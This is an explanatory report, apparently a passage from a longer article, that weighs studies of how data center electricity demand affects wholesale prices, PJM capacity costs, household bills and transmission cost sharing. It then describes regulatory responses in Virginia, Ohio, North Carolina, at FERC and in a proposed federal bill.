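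Their model covers the power plants of the lower 48 states hour by hour. For each hour, it finds the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand, and it takes the cost of one more megawatt-hour as the price. The researchers then remove the data centers and compare the two prices. Nobody publishes how much power each data center uses, and only about two-thirds of those in their data report even a maximum. Kay and colleagues estimated the rest and, in the April version, tested four scenarios:

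- Every data center runs at full capacity all the time, which the researchers consider highly unlikely.
- Data centers run at typical industry rates, spread evenly over the day.
- Data centers use the same amount of power but only during business hours.
- Data centers use half as much power as in the second scenario.

The April version held the flow of power between regions fixed and found a national increase of 2% to 6% for 2025. The revision divides the country into 23 regions that trade with one another over lines of limited capacity. Its estimate for 2025 is above that range, but its projection for 2028 is lower than the April projection, which was 20% with moderate construction and 50% with heavy construction and use.

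Trade spreads the price increase to regions with few data centers, according to the revised paper. New York and New England trade with their neighbors, so they may have had a small increase that Feng and You could not separate from other price changes.

About half of the added payments to generators in the revised model go to plants that were already running and whose costs had not changed. In the three-plant example, which covers a hundred hours, one of which is tight, the share is about two-thirds.

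The April model assumes that the same plants would exist without data centers, which probably makes its estimates too high. But it leaves out start-up costs and bids by generators above their costs, both of which can raise prices when supply is tight. In the Southeast and other areas without an organized wholesale market, the model's "price" is the utility's calculated cost of producing a little more power.

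### The disagreement over California

The Bay Area figure is the hardest to reconcile with other research. It is the highest of the Cornell estimates and nearly three times the Dallas Fed's national average, but California is not among the states where Darmouni and colleagues expect the largest effects. They project that by 2035 wholesale prices could rise by 20% to 40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas if nobody builds new plants.

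The size of the area studied could explain much of the difference. The April version of the Dallas Fed model used regions drawn by the Environmental Protection Agency, one of which covers most of California. A model with a single price for that region can't show the effect of power lines into the southern Bay Area reaching capacity. If the southern Bay Area buys 10% of the region's power and its price rises by 20% while prices elsewhere stay the same, the regional average rises by only 2%.

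The choice of year explains less. The Cornell and Dallas Fed estimates both describe 2025. The projection by Darmouni and colleagues is for 2035 and reflects where companies plan to build, which is mostly outside California. But their model suggests that California prices are sensitive to new demand. When they moved a fifth of the planned demand from other regions to California and New York, data centers' electricity bills rose by about 40%.

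The estimates may also differ because of their methods. Actual market prices include congestion and generators' markups, which a model based on running costs can miss, but they also reflect changes that data centers did not cause. An increase of almost 20% is plausible for a congested part of the Bay Area but should not be applied to California as a whole.

### PJM's capacity auctions

A power plant that runs for only a few hours a year may not earn enough from selling energy to stay open, so PJM also pays generators to be available. It forecasts the highest demand for a future year, adds a reserve and holds an auction to buy that much capacity at the lowest cost. As in the energy market, the highest accepted offer generally sets the price for everyone.

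In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts for the year starting in June 2028. The price was $325 per megawatt per day, the maximum FERC allowed, for a total of $16.4 billion over the year. Even at that price, PJM fell short of its reliability standard (PJM, 2026).

The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the prices in the table below. The forecasts of data center demand come from the July edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

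| Year, June to May | Price per megawatt per day | Data center demand in PJM's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW |

The monitor estimates what each auction would have cost if PJM had left data centers out of its forecast, and attributes the difference to them. It attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion to data centers, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, their share is $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges.

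These amounts include data centers that do not exist yet. Of the 21,470 megawatts in the latest forecast, 16,436 are on top of the data center demand already built into PJM's underlying figures. Howland (2026) reported on November 19, in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates wanted PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

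Other customers won't necessarily pay the full $6.3 billion, because data centers pay for capacity too. If data centers use all 21,470 megawatts and pay $325 per megawatt per day, they will contribute about $2.5 billion, leaving $3.8 billion for everyone else. If many of them open late or never open, other customers will pay more. PJM points out that the auction total overstates what customers pay, since some utilities own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

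The monitor's method attributes the whole difference to data centers, although removing the same amount of any other demand would also have lowered the price. The price also depends on supply, and New Jersey's investigators say that uncertainty about data center growth and about PJM's own rules has discouraged investment in new plants. The price cap, by contrast, lowers the monitor's estimate. According to Utility Dive, the monitor calculated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in the first two auctions that used it.

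From January to July 2026, the total cost of wholesale power in PJM, including transmission, averaged $116.53 per megawatt-hour. The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculates that it would have averaged $106.05 without the effect of data centers on capacity prices. The difference of $10.48 is 9% of the total.

The total had been $79.57 a year earlier. Energy accounted for $23.96 of the increase, capacity for $11.23 and transmission for $1.14. The monitor's $10.48 figure excludes any effect of data centers on energy or transmission, so the Dallas Fed's estimate for energy prices would be in addition to it.

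Much of the rise in energy prices had causes other than data centers. In 2025 the average energy price in PJM rose by half, to $50.73, and fuel and related costs accounted for 58.5% of the increase, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026). Data centers may still have contributed to the fuel component, because higher demand brings in power plants that burn more fuel per megawatt-hour.

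### From the wholesale price to the bill

A 15% increase in the wholesale price adds much less than 15% to a household's bill, because the bill also covers wires, capacity and other costs. PJM's energy price in 2025 was $50.73 per megawatt-hour. If data centers raised it by 15%, it would have been $44.11 without them, a difference of 0.66 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the national average household price of 17.30 cents, that is an increase of about 4%, or $66 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

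The monitor's $10.48 for capacity adds another 1.05 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $105 a year for the same household. Penn State describes the cost of new capacity for data centers as a small part of household bills, and $105 is about 6% of a typical annual bill. But it is many times the $3 to $7 a year calculated earlier for transmission costs that data centers had not covered. Both wholesale figures assume that the household's supplier buys everything at market prices. In Virginia, Dominion owns many of the plants that serve its customers, so its earnings from higher prices can offset part of the cost.

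New demand can also lower bills by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Suppose households pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for wholesale power and 7 cents for fixed costs, and data centers then raise the wholesale price by 6.9% and total sales by 5%. The wholesale part rises to 10.69 cents and the fixed part falls to 6.67, so the total rises from 17 cents to 17.36. If households had instead started with 6 cents for wholesale power and 11 cents for fixed costs, the total would have fallen to 16.89 cents. In this example, bills fall only if fixed costs make up more than about 59% of the price and the data centers require no new lines. According to the April version of the Dallas Fed paper, the fixed share would also have to be very high for bills to fall.

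Contracts delay the effect of higher wholesale prices on household bills. Many utilities that own no power plants buy power for their customers years in advance. If a utility replaces a third of its contracts each year, a 0.66-cent wholesale increase raises its rates by a total of 0.22 cents in the first year, 0.44 cents by the second, and the full 0.66 cents by the third. A household with a fixed-price plan pays nothing more until the plan ends. Statistical studies of retail rates may therefore miss recent wholesale increases.

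Capacity prices also reach bills after a delay, because PJM sets them before the year in which they apply. The July 2024 auction raised the price to $269.92, which took effect in June 2025. For a household that draws 2.3 kilowatts at the peak, the annual capacity cost would have risen from about $24 to about $225, or $17 more a month. Colorado Newline's *AI data centers are using more power* reported that customers had been warned to expect roughly $25 more a month from that June. The $6.3 billion from the latest auction won't start to reach bills until June 2028.

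High prices should eventually attract new power plants, which would bring prices down again. *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that existing customers are likely to lose in the short run, and that they recover their losses later only if data centers finance the capacity they need and do not have too much bargaining power. In the model by Darmouni and colleagues, building enough local supply nearly eliminates the harm to the rest of the economy but requires $300 billion to $800 billion of investment. Efficient gas plants now cost 65% more than forecasters expected before 2022, and a turbine shortage is slowing their construction.

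## Studies that find little or no shift to households

New lines and higher wholesale prices push household bills up, but the rate a utility charges also depends on how many kilowatt-hours it sells. Most studies of the rates customers actually paid find that data centers raised household prices by about 1% or less, and one finds that data centers lowered them.

### How a new customer can lower the average price

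Much of a utility's spending, such as the yearly cost of its lines and substations, stays the same however much power its customers use. Suppose these fixed costs come to $1 billion a year and the utility sells 10 terawatt-hours, or 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Fixed costs then account for 10 cents of the price of each kilowatt-hour. Data centers arrive and buy another 2 terawatt-hours. If the upgrades to serve them cost $100 million a year, the average falls:

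($1,000 million + $100 million) ÷ 12 billion kWh = 9.2 cents

If the upgrades cost $300 million a year, the average rises to 10.8 cents. The break-even point is $200 million a year, the revenue from 2 billion kilowatt-hours at the old average of 10 cents.

A lower average rate does not guarantee lower rates for households, because large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour. Suppose the upgrades cost $150 million and the data centers pay only 5 cents per kilowatt-hour toward fixed costs, or $100 million. The average over all customers falls to 9.6 cents, but everyone except the data centers now pays 10.5 cents. The other customers break even only if the upgrades cost the same amount as the data centers pay toward fixed costs.

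Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, apply the same reasoning to the cost of generating power. In their example, wholesale power in the Northeast costs about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and building a gas plant to meet new demand adds less than 4 cents, even at today's higher construction costs. Customers in the region were paying more than 10 cents on average, so new demand should lower the average. But the example leaves out new transmission lines, the cost that Feng and You measured. It also applies only to small increases in demand because, as Watten and colleagues acknowledge, a large increase can raise the market price that every generator receives.

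### Comparisons between states

The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, compared the number of data centers in each state with the state's electricity price. The correlation was -0.053 on a scale from -1 to 1, which is practically zero. This is weak evidence, because each data center counts the same, whether it is a small server room or a campus that draws a gigawatt. Developers also look for cheap power, so prices in the states they choose could rise a lot and still be below average.

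A better test looks at how prices changed. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), examines these changes in the 48 contiguous states between 2019 and 2024. The researchers work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and the US Department of Energy funds their research on electricity prices. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much of each state's price change is associated with each of several factors, including growth in electricity sales, rooftop solar, reliance on natural gas and state renewable energy requirements.

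Electricity prices tended to fall after inflation in the states where sales grew most, and generally rose in states where sales shrank. According to the American Public Power Association, this link was among the most stable results in the study. The model explains 86% of the variation in price changes, although it requires a separate adjustment for California. Wildfire costs helped push prices there up by 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the increase in any other state.

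The study measured growth in all electricity use, including by homes and factories. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), slides prepared with The Brattle Group, adds that large data center demand does not appear to change the result.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, since high prices lead customers to use less, install solar panels or move. Wiser and colleagues reply that demand responds little to price within five years. A common estimate is that a 10% price increase cuts use by about 1% in the short run. Even so, Wiser doesn't claim that data centers will always bring prices down. *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025) is subtitled "It could go either way: it's not preordained!"

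### The 1947 highway plan

In a study from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded largely by electric utilities, Watten and colleagues tried to separate the effect of data centers from the reasons companies chose particular states. To do this, they needed an instrumental variable, something that influenced where companies built data centers but had no other connection to electricity prices.

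They chose the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Telecommunications companies later laid fiber-optic cable along the interstates, and data centers need fast fiber connections. Electricity prices in 2020 could not have influenced the 1947 plans.

Suppose two states have similar populations and economies, but one has more planned highway. It also has 20% more data center capacity, and its household electricity price is 0.7% lower. If the highways affect the price only by attracting data centers, then 20% more capacity lowers the price by 0.7%, and 10% more lowers it by 0.35%.

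Watten and colleagues studied 2015 to 2024, when companies added 21.3 gigawatts of data centers. They report that household electricity prices fell 3.5% for each doubling of data center capacity, but on the logarithmic scale they used, a doubling works out to a fall of about 2.4%.

They also calculate that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's rate by about 6%. They got that figure by applying their ten-year estimate to this period. Their estimate using only data from 2019 to 2024 is half as large, which would mean a decrease of about 3%.

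One weakness of the method is that highway length is only loosely related to data center capacity in the ten-year sample. The usual measure of that relationship is 7.9, below the common threshold of 10, although it is 21.6 for the later period. A test designed for weak instruments still rules out a price increase, but the decrease could be anywhere from 1.4% to 12.1% on the authors' scale.

Correcting for companies' choice of location also changes the estimate greatly, from a fall of 0.1% in an ordinary comparison of states in the same region to a fall of 3.5% when the highway plan is used. If both figures are right, companies must have favored states where prices were rising for other reasons. Watten and colleagues suggest that utilities able to connect customers quickly may have higher costs, but they call this speculative. Alternatively, highways may affect electricity prices in some other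 way, perhaps by attracting warehouses and factories that also share fixed costs. Watten and colleagues control for each state's population and economic output, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The highway plan is fixed, so it cannot explain year-to-year price changes within a state. The estimate depends instead on differences between states within 16 regions. California, Texas, New York and Florida are each their own region, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Two of the grids in the Cornell study are in California and Texas.

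Watten and colleagues also looked for signs that businesses were shifting costs to households. Within a state, a 10% increase in sales to commercial and industrial customers was associated with a 1% lower household price. They take this as evidence against widespread subsidies, though it is a correlation and covers all businesses, not just data centers.

The study's evidence that data centers did not noticeably raise average state rates before 2025 is stronger than its evidence that they lowered rates by any particular amount. The ordinary comparisons, which don't rely on the highway plan, also showed effects close to zero.

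### Studies of utilities and neighborhoods

Most utilities charge the same household rates across their territory, so comparing utilities can reveal effects that a state average would hide. Ryu and Hiatt, the University of Southern California researchers who measured congestion on California's grid, examined utilities' retail rates from 2015 to 2025. When a utility's data center capacity doubled, its household price was 0.62% higher, a difference of $1.00 to $1.06 per megawatt-hour. That is about $10 a year for a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

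The increase appeared mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities. Ryu and Hiatt found no statistically significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers. Cooperatives and city-owned utilities may be less able to protect themselves against changes in wholesale prices. Many cooperatives serve rural areas, so the result gives some support to Feng and You's finding that rural households are more exposed.

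Hiatt co-wrote *Rising Electricity Rates*, a summary of the work for the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that blames rising rates largely on wind and solar power. The summary cautions that the retail result is an association. Fast-growing areas may attract data centers and have rising rates for unrelated reasons, which would make the data centers' effect on rates look larger than it is.

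A November 2026 working paper by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine finds a similarly small effect on households and a larger one on industry. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* that the researchers studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimate that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40. These amounts are about 4% of the total increase in household prices in those years and 15% of the increase in industrial prices. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $17 more.

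The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Watts Behind the AI Revolution*, a description of the research project, names two methods. The first, difference-in-differences, compares the change in prices at utilities that gained data centers with the change at utilities that did not. If prices rose by 4 cents at utilities with new data centers and 3.8 cents at the others, the method attributes 0.2 cents to data centers. The second, synthetic control, compares a utility that gained data centers with a weighted mix of other utilities that matches its earlier price path. Both methods assume that prices would have continued to move together without the data centers.

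The effect may be larger for industrial customers because wholesale power makes up more of their bill and local wires less. The utilities in the sample may also be unusual. If $5.40 per megawatt-hour was 15% of the increase in industrial prices, the total increase was about 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly twice the national rise since 2019.

Rana and colleagues found no discernible increase from data centers belonging to the largest technology companies. The increases came from colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses. Effects on households were smaller where the utility had experience with large industrial customers and was already using more of its equipment. The researchers received no funding from the companies they discuss, but Netessine was an Amazon Scholar, an academic working part-time with the company, until April 2026.

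Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University looked for effects closer to the data centers. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) describes how Garimella's team linked 2,277 data centers to household electricity bills reported in census surveys. The data cover 22,834 areas, based on ZIP codes, in 24 states from 2014 to 2024. Bills were $2.09 a month higher in areas with a data center. The difference shrank to $0.90 and was no longer statistically significant when the team compared only areas with similar bills beforehand.

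When the team grouped the areas by utility, it estimated an increase of $0.35 a month. Giving larger utilities more weight changed the estimate to a decrease of $2.00. Neither result was distinguishable from zero.

The table converts the household results into yearly amounts for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours and pays $1,730. Garimella's amounts are changes in actual bills, so they don't depend on that assumption.

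| Study | Years | Change studied | Effect on yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | Data center growth in the average customer's state, 2019 to 2024 | About $50 to $100 less |
| Ryu and Hiatt | 2015–2025 | Doubling of a utility's data center capacity | About $10 more |
| Rana and colleagues | 2020–2025 | All data centers added at the utilities studied | About $17 more |
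| Garimella, grouped by utility | 2014–2024 | Data centers opening in a utility's territory | $4 more to $24 less, neither significant |

The two studies with data through 2025 find small increases, while the two that stop in 2024 find a decrease or no clear effect. Data centers may have started to raise prices in 2025, but the studies also differ in their methods and in the utilities they cover, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

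### The industry-funded review

Beer and colleagues at the consultancy E3 reviewed 11 studies and interviewed four experts. They concluded that there is no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers in the past. The Data Center Coalition funded the review and read it before publication, but E3 says the conclusions are its own.

E3 also produced two of the main pieces of evidence. In a 2024 study for Virginia's legislature, E3 found no past or present shift of costs from data centers to households or small businesses. In another study, it found that Amazon data centers in four utility territories brought in an average of $3.4 million more per site than they cost to serve.

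These two studies compare what data centers pay with the grid costs they cause, so they conflict with the Cornell study more directly than the studies of rates do. The result depends on how the analyst assigns costs. If data centers were the reason for half of the new transmission lines but pay for transmission in proportion to their peak demand, an analyst using the usual procedure would find no shift, while one using Feng and You's method would find a large one.

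Beer and colleagues acknowledge that few quantitative studies exist and that many show only correlation. They report that one of the 11 studies, by Yue and Zeng of Georgia Tech, found a small average increase in local rates after the first data center opened in some counties. The Virginia legislature's review also projected that data center costs could raise household bills if the state did not change how it sets rates, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab.

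### Costs that have not reached the data

Most of these studies cover a period when construction was slower. The 21.3 gigawatts in the EPRI study took ten years to build across 48 states, while developers have announced projects that would total 38.9 gigawatts by 2030 in Texas alone. PJM's first large increase in capacity prices took effect in June 2025, after the data in three of the studies end.

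Nationally, average household prices rose by more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025, after roughly keeping pace with it from 2019 to 2024, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends the earlier research through 2025. It found that average prices for all customers rose 2.6% after inflation that year and were 3% higher than in 2019, Utility Dive reported. Nearly all of the real increase since 2019 therefore came in 2025. Fuel prices and storm repairs also contributed, so the timing alone doesn't show that data centers were responsible.

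The delay between investment and rate increases makes the problem worse. Suppose a data center opens in 2023, the line built for it enters service in 2025, and the utility raises rates in 2026. A study that ends in 2024 includes two years of the data center's purchases, which help pay for the existing grid, but none of the cost of its line. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which compared counties from 2010 to 2024, found a "grid construction lag" three years after a county's first data center.

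Some of the researchers tested for delayed effects. Watten and colleagues found no change in prices in the first year after new data centers opened, and they argue that the price-lowering effect takes time to appear. This is some evidence against a hidden increase, but it doesn't cover lines that utilities hadn't yet charged for by 2024. Garimella found some increases four to five years after an opening, but few data centers had been open that long, and the pattern did not clearly appear when the team grouped areas by utility. Wiser and colleagues repeated their analysis over longer and shorter periods, but they say a model of 48 states cannot capture differences in how utilities recover their costs.

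Ryu and Hiatt, who studied years when most regions had enough power plants, expect price effects could grow as supplies tighten. Watten and colleagues agree that equipment shortages could reverse their result, and suggest delaying connections or charging the extra cost to data centers. Another risk is that utilities build for demand that never arrives, which would spread fixed costs over fewer kilowatt-hours than planned, as Watten told Rogelberg (2026) in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*.

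### Costs that state comparisons miss

A comparison between states can miss a cost that they share. If PJM builds a line for data centers in Virginia and the charge raises rates by 1% in both Virginia and Maryland, comparing the two states would show no effect from the line. If the data centers also lower Virginia's average rate by sharing the state's fixed costs, Virginia's rates would fall relative to Maryland's, even if households in both states were paying more than before.

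Wholesale trade, which Kay and colleagues found spreads price increases to regions with few data centers, blurs the comparison in the same way.

Watten and colleagues tested whether data centers in neighboring states affected a state's prices. An ordinary comparison found no effect. The test based on the highway plan found a small increase, but the plan predicted neighbors' data centers so poorly that the result is compatible with a rise or fall of any size. In a brief on the study, they accurately write that they found no evidence of effects across state borders, but the highway test had little chance of detecting any.

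Garimella also tested whether a data center affected bills in other areas served by the same utility and found no increase. But the team's method cannot isolate the cost of PJM's capacity market, which Garimella considers a bigger risk to New Jersey than any single nearby data center.

### How rates can fall while data centers underpay

Studies of rates test whether customers pay more than they would have without data centers. Feng and You asked whether each group paid for the new transmission it made necessary. The answers can differ, as in the example of the utility with $1 billion of fixed costs. Data centers use one-sixth of its power, so if every customer pays the same average rate, they pay one-sixth of every cost, old and new.

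| Yearly cost of upgrades for data centers | Data centers' payment toward upgrades | Data centers' payment toward older costs | Change in other customers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $17 million | $167 million | $83 million less |
| $200 million | $33 million | $167 million | No change |
| $300 million | $50 million | $167 million | $83 million more |

In every row, data centers pay 17% of the cost of the upgrades they caused, so a study like Cornell's would report 17% each time. A study of rates would find a decrease in the first row, no change in the second and an increase in the third. Feng and You's finding that data centers paid 38% of their attributed cost therefore doesn't show whether household rates went up, and a fall in rates doesn't show that data centers paid for their own lines.

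The earlier estimates for real grids fall at different points in this range. Dominion's zone in Virginia resembles the first row if only connection costs are counted, but is close to the second if regional lines are included. The Texas model is slightly past the break-even point if data centers keep running through the peaks.

The studies also cover different costs and mostly different years. The CBS News figures on who caused and who paid for new transmission are for 2025 and leave out power plants and local wires. A retail rate includes all three, so cheaper generation or slower spending on local wires could hide an increase in transmission charges.

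Even if the years matched, the transmission shortfall would be hard to detect in retail rates. Based on Cornell's totals, it comes to an estimated $3 to $7 a year per household, or 0.2% to 0.4% of a $1,730 annual bill. Ryu and Hiatt's estimate for a doubling of data center capacity is larger than that, and the range in the EPRI study spans more than ten percentage points. A study could therefore find no significant effect on rates even if the whole shortfall that Feng and You report exists.

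Whether households subsidize data centers depends on the definition of a subsidy. Economists often say that a group is subsidized only if it pays less than the extra cost of serving it. By that definition, data centers in the first row receive no subsidy, because they pay $184 million in total and add $100 million in costs. But other customers still pay $83 million toward upgrades they did not need. *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, from the environmental group NRDC, calls such claims about rates "as much a matter of perspective as math".

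## Rules that make data centers pay more of the cost

State and federal regulators have started to change the rules without settling whether households subsidize data centers. A regulator can charge a data center for the equipment that serves it alone, make it pay for power it reserves but does not use, or raise its transmission charges and credit the money to other customers. These rules deal mainly with grid costs and do little about wholesale and capacity prices, which account for most of the estimated increase in household bills in both Texas and PJM.

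### Virginia's order on connection costs

On July 31, 2026, Virginia's utility regulator, the State Corporation Commission, ordered Dominion Energy to charge new large customers directly for some of the transmission equipment they need. Dominion had been spreading those costs across all its customers. According to Utility Dive, the order covers "direct connect" facilities, which are a large customer's substations and the lines that link them to the grid. Dominion had 90 days, until late October, to propose the detailed policy in a new case.

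The policy will apply only to new or expanding customers, who won't necessarily pay the whole cost of their connections up front. According to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*, Dominion will subtract from that cost the ordinary transmission charges it expects to collect from the customer, who then pays the rest.

That subtraction could wipe out most of the payment. The 58 connection projects in Dominion's zone on Mike Jacobs's 2024 list cost an average of $34 million, for an average request of 141 megawatts. Based on the earlier estimate of transmission costs in the zone, a data center of that size would pay about $9 million a year in ordinary charges. Ignoring interest, its up-front payment depends on how many years of charges Dominion subtracts:

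| Years of charges subtracted | Amount subtracted | Up-front payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $34 million |
| One | $9 million | $25 million |
| Two | $18 million | $16 million |
| Four | $36 million | None |

If Dominion subtracted four years of charges, the order would change nothing for an average project. A connection that cost twice as much would still require a payment of about $32 million, so the order may matter most for unusually expensive connections. Governor Abigail Spanberger said that data centers would pay "the full cost" of the transmission they require and that Virginians would save "hundreds of millions of dollars". Her office did not publish a calculation of the savings.

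The order also does not change who pays for many costs. *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* (2026), by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a party to the case, lists transmission projects regulators have already approved, new power plants, and the higher cost of securing power for peak hours.

The commission has not yet decided who will pay for larger upgrades farther from the data center. In the new case, it may consider charging them to individual data centers or to the largest users as a group. Henrico Citizen's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* gives the example of Valley Link, a planned 115-mile line that would bring more power to northern Virginia. The commission could reassign only the part of the cost that PJM charges to Virginia.

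*Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that Dominion and the technology companies had asked the commission to wait and see how its other recent changes worked before adding more. After the order, Dominion said that Virginia already had some of the strongest protections in the country and that the new policy would add to them.

Amazon and Google wanted the payments to be voluntary. Amazon argued that developers should be able to pay for their own infrastructure in exchange for a faster connection. A company with an expensive connection would then have little reason to pay unless it needed the speed. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision* that Microsoft took steps to keep its right to appeal, which it had until November to use.

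### Duke's federal transmission rules

On October 9, 2026, FERC approved transmission rules that Duke Energy Carolinas had proposed for large users. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*, reports that the rules are meant to protect Duke's customers from the cost of bringing large users online. Commissioner David Rosner called them "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections". He also said consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" and suggested that FERC may need to do more.

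The Duke rules differ from the Virginia order because FERC does not set retail rates. They can keep one power company's data center customers from raising transmission costs for another company's customers, but they cannot reduce the share that households pay within Duke's retail territory.

The Virginia commission also imposed its policy on Dominion, while Duke wrote its own. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* notes that FERC's June 2026 orders on large users apply only to regional grid operators. The orders do not bind Duke Energy Carolinas, which is outside those operators' areas.

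The data center rate that FERC rejected in 2025, part of an earlier Duke agreement, shows how direct assignment can go wrong. Lockhart Power, a utility that uses Duke's lines, wanted another 200 megawatts, which required about $40 million in upgrades. Lockhart would have paid for all the upgrades over five years and then, if it renewed, used the network for free.

Suppose Duke's ordinary charge were $30 per kilowatt a year. A 200-megawatt customer would normally owe $6 million a year, so ten free years would cost Duke's other customers $60 million, more than the cost of the upgrades. In a separate opinion on the case, a FERC commissioner urged Duke to charge its ordinary rate after the first five years, because Lockhart would still be using the whole network.

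### Minimum payments in Ohio and Virginia

Direct assignment does not help if a data center pays for its own substation but uses far less power than the utility planned for. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they subscribe to, even if they use less, according to WRI, an environmental research group.

Suppose a utility spends $10 million a year on equipment for a data center that reserves 100 megawatts. If the data center uses everything it reserved, a charge of $100 per kilowatt a year covers the full cost, and a charge of $50 covers half. The table shows how much other customers pay in each case.

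| Data center's use | Cost to others at $100 per kilowatt | Cost to others at $50 per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 megawatts | $0 | $5 million |
| 50 megawatts, no minimum | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| 50 megawatts, 85% minimum | $1.5 million | $5.75 million |

At the higher charge, the minimum payment removes 70% of the cost to other customers. At the lower charge, it removes less than a quarter, because most of the shortfall would exist even if the data center used all its power. A minimum payment protects other customers if expected demand never appears, but it does not correct a rate that is too low. Feng and You's finding that data centers paid 38% of the cost attributed to them mostly concerns rates that are too low.

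Virginia has gone further than a single minimum. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) created a separate rate class, GS-5, for Dominion customers that use or reserve at least 25 megawatts and whose average demand is at least 75% of their peak. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main terms are:

- Customers pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and 60% of the generation.
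- New customers sign 14-year contracts, which can include up to four years of gradually increasing demand.
- A customer that leaves early owes the minimum payments for the rest of the contract.
- New customers put up collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, less a reduction of up to 70% for those with good credit.

A data center that uses half of the power it reserved will pay for 60% of the generation, only slightly more than it would with no minimum. The lower figure makes some sense, since Dominion can sell unused power to others but cannot sell the use of an idle substation. But generation usually costs more than transmission, so the remaining 40% could be a large sum if market prices are low. The generation minimum also excludes PJM's capacity charges.

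These terms do not guarantee that data centers, not households, will pay for any infrastructure left without a user, although Dominion claims in WTVR's *Data center demand surges* that they do. Customers can cut their reserved capacity by 20% at no cost if they give three years' notice. In the example, this would lower the minimum from 85 megawatts to 68 and raise the cost to others at the higher charge from $1.5 million to $3.2 million.

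Even after a full 14-year contract, customers would owe $650 million of the original investment in the hypothetical $1 billion line. If the data center closed then, everyone else would have to pay for the line or find a new user for it.

The new contract and collateral rules do not apply to customers that sign service agreements before 2027. By October 2026, Dominion already had about 12,000 megawatts of data center capacity under contract. Existing customers will still owe the minimum payments unless they began service before 2016.

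The case for a separate class rests partly on a Dominion study of what each group of customers paid in 2024. Dominion earned a 3.01% return on its transmission investment from the customers that will make up the new class, less than from any class except outdoor lighting. It earned 22.41% from the large customers that will remain in their old class. These figures suggest that other businesses, as well as households, were paying more so that the largest users could pay less. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study divided costs differently from Dominion's transmission rates. But according to DiGangi (2026), in *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*, a commission attorney said in July 2026 that a "glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of new large users remained whichever method Dominion used.

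The commission's July order also addressed this problem. Besides requiring direct assignment, it approved a new way of dividing Dominion's transmission costs that counts forecast growth in large users' demand and the 85% minimum. This lowered the planned increase for a typical household from $2.90 a month to $0.94, a saving of about $24 a year. The use of forecasts directly addresses the delay in updating cost shares that Fengqi You described. If the forecasts are wrong, regulators will have to correct the shares later.

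Other regulators are adopting similar protections. Duke has proposed to North Carolina's regulators a minimum bill that would last at least ten years and replace the confidential agreements it now negotiates with each large customer, according to Canary Media's *Duke Energy proposes special rules for data centers in North Carolina*. FERC's June orders call for "cost recovery agreements" in the regional markets. These would make a data center pay for infrastructure built for it even if it never opens, according to Rosner (2026) in *Commissioner Rosner’s Remarks*.

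### Higher charges credited to other customers

US senators from both parties have proposed a broader change. Their Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) would require utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' charges. In *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimate that the bill's changes to federal transmission pricing could collect $55 billion from data centers, $35 billion more than they might pay under current policy. The researchers work at the consultancy Grid Strategies, and the philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures supported the work.

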